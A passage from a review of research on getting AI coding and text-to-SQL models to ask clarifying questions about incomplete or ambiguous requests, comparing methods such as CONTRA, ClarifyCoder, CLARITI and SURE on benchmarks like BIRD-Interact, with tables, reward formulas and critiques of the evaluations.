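This was a misreading of the first sentence, and the user had nothing to clarify.

The other task asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given text. The students deleted the sample showing that "ABC" should become "ABCBA". The model then appended the whole text backwards, giving "ABCCBA". This is a palindrome but not the shortest one, so the model had ignored the word "shortest".

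On tasks like these, a method that correctly asks nothing loses recall. CONTRA's check for answered questions should remove exactly these questions. It's hard to know how common such tasks are, but if there are many, all four methods are somewhat better than their recall suggests.

Memorisation may also reduce the effect of the answers. The LiveCodeBench problems are public, and although Fang and colleagues favoured recent ones, they acknowledge that models may have seen the original descriptions in training. A model that had seen a description could fill a gap from memory without asking.

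*CONTRA* also doesn't give the models' pass rates with no questions or with the complete descriptions, so there is no way to tell how much asking questions could have improved the results. In the July test, the models' pass rates were 8 to 20 points lower on incomplete tasks than on complete ones, even when they could ask questions.

### Claude Code and OpenHands with a small model

A harness is the software that gives a model instructions and tools. Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with two harnesses, OpenHands and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. All three ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released openly in August 2026 (Yicai, *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型*, 2026).

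| System | Questions asked | Gold questions among them | Precision | Recall | F1 | Complete tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 139 | 29 | 20.9% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 4 of 80 |
| OpenHands | 272 | 39 | 14.3% | 8.4% | 10.6% | 26 of 80 |
| CONTRA | 504 | 96 | 19.0% | 20.7% | 19.9% | 4 of 80 |

CONTRA's F1 was about twice that of either harness, but for a different reason than with the larger models. Its precision was slightly lower than Claude Code's, and it found more gaps because it asked 3.6 times as many questions. Like Claude Code, it asked about only four of the complete tasks. It could ask at most 20 questions about those four, so at least 388 of its 408 unneeded questions were about incomplete tasks and don't count toward the false positive rate.

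The comparison doesn't show how often Claude Code asks when it runs on one of Anthropic's own models. The tasks also have no repository to explore, which leaves a coding harness very little to work with. CONTRA did much worse with Qwen than with GPT-5-mini, so it can't make up for a weak model.

Fang and colleagues also built a Claude Code plugin that lists the decisions a request left open once the agent has finished coding, so the developer can review them then instead of answering questions beforehand. In one demonstration, the agent was asked to add support for the Brotli compression format to a Python library. It enabled every format that an underlying library supported, including zstd. The plugin pointed this out and supplied a test that showed how the result differed from enabling Brotli alone.

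In a test on 40 single-function changes from six Python projects, the plugin listed 262 decisions, an average of more than six per function, although half of the tasks had supposedly complete descriptions. Of these decisions, 116 came only from an independent review of the code, which did not see the agent's own report. The experiment didn't measure how many of the decisions a developer would want to hear about. Developers may find reviewing a finished change less annoying than answering questions, but a long list after every small edit would soon annoy them too.

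### Weaknesses of the comparison

A sensible question counts as an error if it isn't on the gold list, whereas Liu and Erdelt gave credit for such questions in their database study. Counting them as errors is less of a problem here than it would be with everyday requests, because the competition problems had careful descriptions before the students deleted anything. It also lowers the scores of methods that ask many questions more than it lowers the score of direct prompting, so it probably makes CONTRA look slightly worse than it is.

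The size of the gold list is unclear. The task counts in *ClarifyCodeBench* add up to 690 gold questions, but every recall figure in *CONTRA* fits a list of 463, and the pass rates fit 328 tasks instead of 419. Fang and colleagues don't mention either reduction. If the list did shrink, a question about one of the dropped gaps would count as an error. All the methods seem to use the same list, so this is unlikely to change their ranking.

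The matching is less of a concern. GPT-4o judges each question three times, and the majority verdict counts. On a sample of questions from the July test, its verdicts agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That check didn't cover the questions CONTRA writes, which may have a different style. But matching errors would have to favour CONTRA heavily to explain its lead.

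A more serious problem is that one team built the benchmark, invented CONTRA and ran the competing methods. The intent agent was meant for long tasks in repositories, not short problems like these. ClarifyGPT lost most of its benefit in its original tests without worked examples in its prompts, and Fang and colleagues don't say whether their version includes any. They also describe no separate set of tasks for developing CONTRA, so they may have adjusted it to suit the benchmark. They released code for the checks and the final selection, but not the experiment records.

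All the models ran at low reasoning effort. This may disadvantage direct prompting, which has only one reply to look for gaps, while CONTRA makes many separate calls. In the July results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 questions per task without extended reasoning and 0.24 with it, which suggests that more reasoning wouldn't help much. But this was the only model that Fang and colleagues tested both ways, and they limited its replies to 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text) even with reasoning on. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test in which agents build new software for a simulated client, uses the maximum reasoning effort and sets no fixed limit on the number of questions. A fairer test of CONTRA would let direct prompting reason and ask questions as freely, with a total computing budget equal to CONTRA's.

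## Training a model to ask

Unlike prompts, intent agents and CONTRA, training changes the model's weights, so that it asks more readily or asks better questions. A developer can train the model that writes the code, or leave it unchanged and train a second model that only asks questions. Researchers have tried both and got more useful questions, but the programs didn't always improve.

### Teaching the coder with altered problems

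Wu and colleagues argue that a coding model should recognise an unclear request without a team of agents. They suspect that models rarely ask questions because of the data used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. For coding models, these data mostly pair complete requests with programs, so they include very few cases in which a question is the right response.

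ClarifyCoder, a system by Wu and colleagues, trains a model on flawed programming problems paired with clarifying questions. The problems came from APPS, a set of 10,000 taken from competition sites and similar sources. Google's Gemini wrote an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version of each one. It then compared each altered problem with the original and wrote questions whose answers would resolve the differences. The questions couldn't mention the original, because the trained model would never see it. This produced 29,896 examples, about 10,000 for each kind of defect.

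Each example pairs a problem *p* with the questions *a* that the model should ask. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, p),

where aₜ is the t-th token of the questions. The loss L is small when the model considers every token of the reference questions likely. Ordinary coding examples have the same form, with a program in place of the questions, so the two kinds are easy to mix. Wu and colleagues tried mixes in which asking examples made up between 20% and 100% of the total.

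They fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on altered versions of the HumanEval tasks. One task has a description that breaks off in the middle of a sentence: the function should return True "if there are two distinct elements in the list that". DeepSeek Coder ignored the gap and wrote this program:

```python
def candidate(l):
    seen = set()
    for num in l:
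        if num in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(num)
    return False
```

The program checks whether any number occurs twice, which has little to do with the sentence. ClarifyCoder replied that the description seemed incomplete and asked what the function should return if the list has two distinct elements.

### More questions, fewer correct programs

The table compares the original model with two versions of ClarifyCoder. The loss covers both the problem text and the questions in the standard version, but only the questions in the other, as in the formula above.

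| Model | Asks about altered tasks | Asks a good question | Pass@1 on altered tasks, after any answers | Pass@1 on original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 24.1% | 21.3% | 42.0% | 73.6% |
| ClarifyCoder, standard | 57.4% | 47.7% | 35.3% | 73.0% |
| ClarifyCoder, loss on questions only | 63.6% | 51.9% | 29.4% | 74.9% |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the share of altered tasks that the model asked about. Giving the original model up to five worked examples, or telling it to reason step by step, had much less effect. Fine-tuning also barely changed the model's ability to write code from a complete description. But on the altered tasks, the model that asked the most questions wrote the fewest correct programs, even though it got answers.

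The loss depends on the kind of defect. These figures are for the version that asked most:

| Defect | Asks, before and after fine-tuning | Pass@1, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 15.2% → 62.8% | 48.1% → 23.7% |
| Contradictory | 1.8% → 48.8% | 67.1% → 35.9% |
| Incomplete | 51.2% → 76.2% | 32.3% → 32.4% |

On contradictory tasks, the original model almost never asked questions and still passed 67%, not far below its score on the unaltered tasks. It may have followed the correct statement of the two that conflicted, or memorized the task, since HumanEval has been public for years. Asking questions could therefore raise the score only a little. But this doesn't explain why the pass rate halved, since a correct answer to an unnecessary question should do no harm.

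A likely cause is the training mix. The published scores for ClarifyCoder match those of the version trained only on examples of asking. Those examples all end with a question, so none shows the model reading an answer and then writing the program. The model may therefore have asked again when it should have written code, or used the answers badly.

When asking examples made up only 20% of the training mix (2,191 examples), the model asked questions on 43.4% of the altered tasks, compared with 24.1% for the original model. A developer who also wants working code would probably do better with a mix like this, ideally with some complete conversations added.

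The benchmark can't show whether ClarifyCoder asks too often, because all its altered tasks have a defect. Wu and colleagues had edited some of the tasks because the defects were too slight to make a model ask. The high pass rate on the original tasks suggests that ClarifyCoder seldom asks about complete descriptions, but only if the instructions in that test allowed it to ask.

CodeQwen1.5 Chat, another model in the comparison, never asked a question and had the highest pass rate on the altered tasks, 47.6%. Wu and colleagues suspect it had seen the original tasks in training.

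### A separate model for the questions

A second model avoids this trade-off because the coder's weights don't change. In *Curiosity by Design*, the trained classifier decides when a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma should write questions. The training data for both came from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers first tried real GitHub discussions, but these were so noisy that they made the model worse.

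The classifier was right 73% of the time. Ten student research assistants preferred the trained model's questions to the untrained Gemma's for precision and focus in 68% of 100 comparisons. They also preferred the final answers in about 80% of 50 comparisons, but the rival system in those comparisons had to answer the vague request without asking anything. That result shows the value of having more information but is weak evidence of the value of training.

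Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a much stronger model for writing questions about bug reports, with 8 billion parameters. It reads the report and writes all its questions at once. A simulated user answers them, and a separate coding agent then starts work with the report and the answers. The coding agent uses Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance.

### Six kinds of missing information

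Before training CLARITI, Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied which questions were worth asking. They took 112 SWE-bench issues that reviewers had rated badly underspecified and sorted the reviewers' comments into six categories. They needed no new categories for another 50 issues.

To measure how much each category matters, they had GPT-5 remove one to three categories at random from issues in SWE-bench Verified and gave 700 of the shortened issues to the coding agent. The agent resolved 43.8% of the issues with the complete text and 23.7% with the shortened text.

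They divided the effect among the categories with Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result fairly among its contributors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent resolves 20% of issues with neither an error message nor a version number, 40% with only the error message, 25% with only the version number, and 50% with both. The error message adds 20 points when added first and 25 when added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 22.5. The version number adds 5 or 10 points, so its value is 7.5. The two values sum to the full 30-point improvement.

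With more categories, the calculation averages over every possible order. For category *i* out of *n*, the value is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other categories and v(S) is the predicted chance of success when the issue contains the categories in S. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained three simple statistical models to make the predictions and averaged the sizes of the resulting values. The table gives each category's share of the total, followed by the share of questions that GPT-5 and CLARITI devoted to it.

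| Category | Example of missing information | Share of estimated effect | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message, or where the code crashes | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | Which function to change, and how | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
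| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | How another library behaves | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

It makes sense that error information comes first, since an error message often names the file where the problem is. The order of the rest is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe the ranking as only a trend. Averaging the sizes of the values also discards their signs, so a high share doesn't prove that the information helps.

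The statistical models predicted the agent's result with more than 80% accuracy, which the paper compares with a baseline of 52%. That baseline is hard to reconcile with the agent's 23.7% success rate on the shortened issues, where always predicting failure would be right about 76% of the time.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that reporters most often leave out information that matters less. The category missing most often in their table is different from the one in their text, so this argument has little support.

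### Questions that a user can answer

A question about an important gap is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. To study this, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and its smaller version GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 shortened issues, and had GPT-5 sort the questions by comparing them with both versions of the issue:

- A question is answerable if the full issue contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't.
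- It is unanswerable if neither version contains the answer.
- It is redundant if the shortened issue already contains the answer.

Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could copy or observe, such as an error trace, an exact version number or a ten-line script that shows the problem. Unanswerable ones were about the program's inner workings, such as the order in which its components run. The differences were statistically significant but small. As the number of questions per issue grew, the share of answerable ones fell and the agent's success rate levelled off.

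The full issue is a rough guide to what a user knows. Vijayvargiya and colleagues recommend asking the user to run a test and share the output, which is good advice for real conversations, but their method would count that request as unanswerable if the issue didn't include the output. The simulated user has the same limitation, so this kind of training favours questions about what the reporter had already written down.

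### Rewards in four stages

CLARITI started as Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Vijayvargiya and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 3,000 shortened issues with suitable questions, much as Wu and colleagues had done. After this step, it often asked for information already in the issue or asked stock questions that would fit any bug.

They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For each of 1,000 further issues, the model wrote eight sets of questions, and another model scored each set from 0 to 1 in four stages:

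1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or recent questions about other issues.
3. Answerability is the share that the full issue answers.
4. Relevance is the average weight of the questions' categories, from 1 for error information to 0.23 for external references.

The reward is the average of the four scores. Suppose a set has four questions, of which one is redundant, none resemble each other or earlier ones, and two are answerable. If their category weights are 1, 0.6, 0.59 and 0.42, the reward is

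(0.75 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.65) / 4 ≈ 0.73.

A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity gets no credit for the later stages. The order matters because the full issue also answers every redundant question, so without the first stage, the model could get a high answerability score by asking about things it had just read.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues decided not to base the reward for questions on whether the coding agent then fixed the bug, because each set of questions would need its own agent run of up to 30 steps, and a failure wouldn't show which question was at fault.

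### CLARITI against GPT-5

The test used 250 shortened issues from repositories that weren't in the training data. The coding agent was the same throughout, and only the source of the questions changed.

| Source of the questions | Questions per issue | Answerable questions | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 33.9% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 36.9% | 35.6% |
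| CLARITI, fine-tuning only | 1.5 | 38.2% | 24.2% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 2.5 | 34.1% | 24.4% |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 2.2 | 39.0% | 32.0% |
| CLARITI, complete | 3.0 | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| None, but with the full issue | 0 | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI is small enough to run on a single graphics card, yet its questions helped the agent about as much as GPT-5's did, and it asked 41% fewer of them. The 1.2-point difference between the two amounts to three issues and could easily be chance. The agent resolved 48 fewer issues when the information was missing, and CLARITI's questions recovered 36 of them.

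Even so, nearly two-thirds of CLARITI's questions had no usable answer, about the same share as GPT-5's. That leaves about 1.1 answerable questions per issue for CLARITI and 1.9 for GPT-5. CLARITI seems to have gained mainly by asking for more valuable information, since more than twice as large a share of its questions asked for error information. Implementation details ranked second, but CLARITI asked less about them, perhaps because people who report bugs seldom know them.

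Removing the answerability reward lowered performance by 12 points. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions clutter the coding agent's instructions and harm its work. Other differences between the trained versions, including chance ones, probably account for part of the drop, because the share of answerable questions fell by only about three points, and GPT-5 nano's questions helped considerably more despite being no more answerable.

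The test again included no complete reports, so CLARITI's false positive rate is unknown. The model does not always ask questions; it asked none on one issue where all of GPT-5's were unanswerable. But unlike an agent that has explored the repository, it asks before anyone has looked at the code.

### When the coder asks for itself

Vijayvargiya and colleagues show that a small trained model can replace GPT-5 as the question-writer. However, they never had the coding model, Seed OSS 36B, write its own questions, so their results don't establish that it needs a separate question-writer. Testing this would require a run in which Seed OSS reads the same reports and asks its own questions first, ideally both before and after similar training.

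Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They trained the same Seed OSS model on vague versions of SWE-bench issues and let it question a simulated user at any point. The model had to find the functions that needed changing, which is easier than fixing them. It was rewarded separately for finding the right functions, sparing the user effort, and following the user's preferences, such as answering questions only at the start.

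The effort part adds 0.05 if the user can answer every question easily. It subtracts 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require them to read code or documentation.

| Model | F1 for finding functions | Low-effort sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Seed OSS 36B, untrained | 38.6% | 43.7% |
| Seed OSS 36B, task reward only | 56.8% | 42.5% |
| Seed OSS 36B, all three rewards | 56.3% | 75.6% |
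| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 36.6% |

If the agent gets a vague task wrong without asking anything, the session doesn't count as low-effort, so the agent can't rely on silence to score well. The task reward alone improved the search for functions as much as all three rewards did, but left the burden on the user unchanged. Adding the other two rewards made the model much easier to work with and hardly reduced its task performance. Training a model to ask therefore doesn't have to make it write fewer correct programs, as it did with ClarifyCoder. Sun and colleagues rewarded the result of the whole conversation, so a model that asked good questions but misused the answers would have scored badly.

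Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on the F1 of its questions. Both its questions and its pass rate improved, and the gains carried over between repository and database tasks. This suggests the model learned something more general than which details one kind of request usually leaves out.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that doesn't ask may not have noticed that information was missing, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which makes it possible to tell these cases apart. The experiments so far use maths and general-knowledge questions instead of code. They test abstention, which means declining to answer directly, either by saying "I don't know" or by asking for clarification.

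Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave two reasoning models questions with missing information and used another model to check whether the reasoning mentioned the gap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B mentioned it in 45% of cases but abstained from answering in only 19%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking mentioned it in 53% and abstained in 21%. Each model therefore answered about six in ten of the questions whose gaps it had mentioned. In the remaining failures, roughly half of all the questions, the reasoning never mentioned the gap.

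Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, interrupted models while they were reasoning about impossible maths problems. Many models that later invented an answer could explain at that point what was wrong with the problem, but the prompt had revealed that the question was unanswerable by asking them why. Liu and colleagues got better evidence by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most of these classifiers could tell impossible problems from solvable ones with over 80% accuracy. When the models considered answering "I don't know", they were less confident in that answer in the cases where they went on to fail.

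Training models to reason at length may be part of the problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with versions of the same models that hadn't been trained this way. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered complete questions. They typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept going. People who took a similar test spent no longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

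To stop this, Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward called SURE. If the reasoning has *n* sentences and sentence *k* is the first to mention missing information, the share that comes afterwards is e = (n − k) / n. The reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × e,

where acc is 1 if the model correctly answers or abstains and 0 otherwise. If the reasoning never mentions a gap, e is 0.

A model that mentions the gap in sentence 10 and abstains in sentence 40 has an e of 0.75 and a reward of 0.625. If it abstains in sentence 12 instead, the reward rises to about 0.92. If it reasons for 40 sentences and then answers anyway, the reward is only 0.125. Because e is always below 1, a correct response gets more than 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.5, so even a quick wrong answer gets less than a slow correct response.

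Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mix of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. The abstract gives an average gain in abstention of 14.7%, while the results section gives 17.5 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by three points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

A reward for correct responses, without the sentence count, did about as well as SURE or better on abstention. In one of the two benchmarks, it raised the smaller models' abstention rate on questions with missing information and similar defects from 69% to 85%, compared with 77% for SURE. SURE's main advantage is that it saves computation. In a separate check on one model, SURE still led the model to abstain on 18% of the answerable questions, compared with 33% for a method based on Liu and colleagues' classifiers.

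Gu and colleagues instead trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop at once if it wasn't. *Curiosity by Design* does something similar, but with a separate classifier. Gu and colleagues also tried prompting the untrained model to check for missing information first.

| Model and method | Mentions the gap | Abstains | Correct on complete questions |
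|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, trained to judge first | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3, trained to judge first | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After training, both models abstained almost every time they detected a gap. With the prompt alone, they already did so in over 90% of these cases. Training also greatly increased the number of gaps DeepSeek detected. Qwen3 detected no more gaps than it had with the prompt, so it still answered more than a quarter of the incomplete questions without detecting that anything was missing.

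## Finding ambiguity in the wording of a database question and in the SQL

Some gaps in a database question are visible in its wording, but others appear only when a model writes the SQL. Someone who asks for the average score in each region may not think about regions with no scores, but the query has to include them or leave them out. Liu and Erdelt compared introspection, which examines the question, with sampling, which examines the SQL, on BIRD-Interact, a benchmark with marked ambiguities and a simulated user.

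### How BIRD-Interact hides information

In *BIRD-INTERACT*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 12 trained annotators introduce ambiguities into complete database tasks. An intent-level ambiguity is a vague expression in the request, such as "elderly people" with no age limit. In an implementation-level ambiguity, the goal is clear but the request omits a detail needed for the SQL, such as the number of decimal places. For each ambiguity, the annotators marked the part of the correct query that resolves it, such as `age > 80`.

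The annotators also removed entries from the knowledge base, a collection of formulas and concepts that comes with each database. In one task, the user wants to know which museum pieces need "urgent care", which means ranking them by a score called AVS. This score combines two other values, IF and CPI. The annotators hid the entry for AVS, so the model can look up IF and CPI but not how to combine them. If it asks what "urgent care" means, the user mentions AVS, and the model has to ask again to get the formula.

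To answer a question, the simulated user first uses a language model to classify it as about a marked ambiguity, about another part of the correct query, or inappropriate, such as a request for the solution. The model then writes a reply based on the relevant part of the query, or refuses. Without the classification step, a simulated user running on Claude Haiku 4.5 mishandled 67.4% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 4.6% when the step was included.

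Each task also has a follow-up request, which the user makes only if the first query is correct. In the first results on the full set of 600 tasks, GPT-5 completed both parts of 8.67% of tasks when it had to follow a fixed conversation, and 17% when it could decide when to ask, explore the database or submit a query. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result in the fixed conversation, at 16.33%.

Newer models have replaced both, but their failures are still informative. Huo and colleagues attributed over 80% of the 50 failed attempts they examined to unresolved ambiguities. Tasks contained about four ambiguities on average, but the models asked about one question per task. GPT-5 did much better when given the clarifying conversations from two other models, so writing SQL wasn't its main weakness.

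The agents' limited budget doesn't explain why they asked so few questions. The default budget for a task with four ambiguities was 20 units. A question used 2 units, submitting a query used 3, and each look at the database used at most 1. An agent could have asked four questions and still had 12 units left.

### Reading the question and comparing queries

Liu and Erdelt used the benchmark's smaller set of 300 tasks. Of its 1,550 marked ambiguities, 826 are intent-level, 459 are implementation-level and 265 are hidden knowledge-base entries.

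For introspection, they used one call to the model, giving it the question, the schema and the remaining knowledge base and telling it to list every ambiguity and write a question about each. Their main sampling method used two calls. In the first, the model wrote ten different SQL interpretations of the question, and in the second, it wrote questions about the differences between them. Unlike ClarifyGPT, this method compares the text of the queries without running them.

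One request is for a function that calculates "the completion status for a vehicle" from its distance data and returns "the result". With introspection, GLM-4.5-Air asked whether the result should be a percentage, a decimal, a description or something else. It did not mention division by zero. The sampled queries showed that gap because they handled the division differently. In simplified form:

```sql
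SUM(dist) / total
SUM(dist) / NULLIF(total, 0)
```

If the total distance is zero, the upper version fails with an error. The lower one returns a null, SQL's marker for a missing value, because `NULLIF` turns the zero into a null before the division. After comparing the queries, the model asked what the function should do when the total distance is zero. The complete request had specified that it should return a null.

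The table shows how many ambiguities of each type the two methods found, averaged over the three open-weight models in the study (GLM-4.5-Air, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B).

| What is unclear | Number marked | Introspection | Sampling | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operation or ranking ("top customers") | 171 | 92% | 82% | 95% |
| The table or column ("users by status") | 157 | 86% | 71% | 94% |
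| A vague word ("recent") | 111 | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| The link to a concept in the knowledge base | 368 | 89% | 91% | 97% |
| Sorting | 130 | 63% | 48% | 70% |
| Handling of missing values | 108 | 20% | 34% | 40% |
| Type of join | 69 | 29% | 59% | 66% |
| Rounding | 115 | 7% | 8% | 13% |
| Division by zero | 12 | 11% | 14% | 17% |

Sampling's clearest advantage was on joins, which combine rows from two tables. An inner join drops rows that have no match in the other table, while a left join keeps all the rows of the first table. A user is unlikely to say which they want, but a model that writes a join has to choose one. In a task about museum collections, the sampled queries led GLM-4.5-Air to ask which join to use, while introspection led it to ask which measure of priority the user meant.

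Division by zero is a poor example of the general pattern, because the benchmark has only 12 such gaps and on average sampling found less than one more of them than introspection did. Sorting goes against the pattern, since it is an implementation detail that introspection found more often than sampling did.

The model doesn't always ask about a difference between the sampled queries. The queries disagreed about rounding in 44% of the tasks where it was a marked ambiguity. In 87% of the cases where the model missed the ambiguity despite this disagreement, it asked nothing about rounding. Liu and Erdelt suggest that it dismissed the difference as cosmetic.

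Not asking about rounding would often be sensible. Annotators marked rounding as ambiguous whenever the correct query contained a rounding function, whether or not a user would care. The benchmark's default test for analytical queries removes rounding before comparing results. A model that never asks about rounding therefore loses recall but can still pass the test.

### What combining the methods adds

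Putting both sets of questions together raised recall for every model:

| Model | Introspection | Sampling | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61.5% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62.8% | 66.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.4% | 52.6% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 56.6% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

Combining the two methods improved on the better single method by at least 6 points for the open-weight models and 4.8 points for Gemini, which is proprietary. But the combined list had 12 to 17 questions per task, about twice as many as either method produced alone, and a longer list will usually cover more gaps.

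Liu and Erdelt also ran introspection ten times and merged the questions, which left nine to 12 per task. Recall was 67.0% for GLM, 69.5% for MiniMax and 63.3% for Qwen. Repetition produced about two-thirds of the improvement that the combination made over a single round of introspection, so much of the combination's benefit seems to come from checking the request more than once rather than from using SQL. The main exception was joins, where repeated introspection found only 42% of the ambiguities on average. Repeated introspection also took 11 model calls, compared with three for the combination, so the combination is still the better choice for finding as many gaps as possible.

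The experiment provides little evidence about unneeded questions because every task was ambiguous. The main sampling method produced at least one question on 98.8% to 100% of the tasks. Since its prompt calls for ten different interpretations, it would probably produce questions about a complete request too.

Precision was 90% to 97% for the combined lists, so nearly all the questions concerned a real ambiguity, but precision doesn't measure whether the user would want to answer them. About ten questions per task remained even after similar ones were merged, and Liu and Erdelt recommend adding a step that ranks them.

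### Why models seemed to miss hidden knowledge

All the methods had a recall of 20% to 30% on the 265 hidden knowledge-base entries. Liu and Erdelt traced most of the low recall to the way the benchmark matches questions to ambiguities, rather than to the models failing to notice that a definition was missing.

When an entry is hidden, the benchmark often lists the same gap twice. In one example, it marks the user's phrase "property leverage" as one ambiguity and the hidden entry "Loan-to-Value Ratio (LTV)" as another. A model that asks how to calculate property leverage has asked about both, but the benchmark gives credit for only one ambiguity per question. It usually credits the phrase in the request and counts the hidden entry as missed.

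Liu and Erdelt changed the scoring so that one question could match several ambiguities. With the same questions, recall on hidden entries rose by about 55 points, to between 72% and 86%. Recall on the other types also rose, by up to 7.8 points, so the new scoring may be slightly more generous in general, but that is far too little to explain the rise on hidden entries.

The corrected figures show that the models usually ask about a concept whose definition is missing, but the models may not be detecting that an entry has been removed. A model could ask about "property leverage" because it detected the gap in the knowledge base or simply because the phrase is vague. The difference hardly matters to the user as long as the answer supplies the formula.

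### Whether better questions lead to correct queries

Liu and Erdelt measured the effect on the final query by giving an agent the list of questions before it started and letting it choose which ones to ask within its budget. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent got the first query right.

| Model | No list | Questions from introspection | Questions from both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
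| GLM-4.5-Air | 16.3% | 25.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.7% | 30.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28.3% | 31.3% | 32.3% |

The combined list raised the benchmark's overall score, which also counts the follow-up request, by about 3 to 7 points. The improvement in first queries was statistically significant for GLM and MiniMax but not for Qwen. Adding the questions from sampling made almost no difference. Most of them are about implementation details, which the benchmark doesn't treat as critical, and the agent couldn't ask everything on the longer list.

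Some of the benefit may come from information in the questions themselves. The model that wrote the list saw the full schema and the available knowledge base, while the agent had to use part of its budget to see them. The agent learns that two columns exist when a question names them as possibilities.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) report newer results with Claude Opus 4.8. They kept only the 171 of the 300 tasks that the model solved when it received all the clarifications in advance, and counted only ambiguities about intent and knowledge. Claude got 22.8% of these tasks right when it could neither explore the database nor ask questions, and 74.3% when it could do both. On average, it asked about 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities per task.

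In 40.4% of the tasks, Claude wrote a correct query without asking about every marked ambiguity. Li and colleagues consider this a weakness because the answer depends on an unconfirmed assumption. It may also mean some questions weren't necessary. The annotators were supposed to ensure that no task could be solved without clarification, but Claude solved more than a fifth of the selected tasks without any.

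Telling the model to ask ten questions instead of two raised accuracy from 64.9% to 88.9%. With ten, however, an average of 2.9 questions concerned minor points and 1.8 had no answer in the task description, so the user had to deal with nearly five questions that did little or nothing to clarify the request.

Li and colleagues also had Claude plan its questions. It planned 4.1 per task but asked only 3.3, often because it became confident enough to write the query after a few answers. Their remedy, PlanPool, keeps the planned questions in a separate list. The model can submit a query only after it has asked or deliberately removed every question on it. An agent with no plan had 73.9% ambiguity recall and 74.3% accuracy. PlanPool raised these to 87.5% and 81.3%. On 225 tasks from the full benchmark, recall rose by 16 points but accuracy stayed at 67.1%.

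They also tested a simple form of sampling, in which the agent wrote a second query and went back to asking questions if the two disagreed. Recall barely changed, at 73.7%. This is consistent with the table of ambiguity types above, where sampling had little advantage on unclear intent, although two queries are a very small sample.

### Questions with more than one correct query

AMBROSIA tests something slightly different, with no user to ask. The model has to write a separate query for every interpretation of an ambiguous question. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, built 846 databases and collected 1,277 questions with three types of ambiguity:

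- In scope ambiguity, a word like "each" can apply in two ways. "What activities does each gym offer?" may ask for a list per gym or only for the activities that all gyms have in common.
- In attachment ambiguity, a phrase can belong to different parts of the sentence. In a request for "writers and editors who have work-for-hire contracts", the condition may apply to both groups or only to the editors.
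- In vagueness, a general word covers several things in the database. The issuer of a financial product could be the bank, the branch or both.

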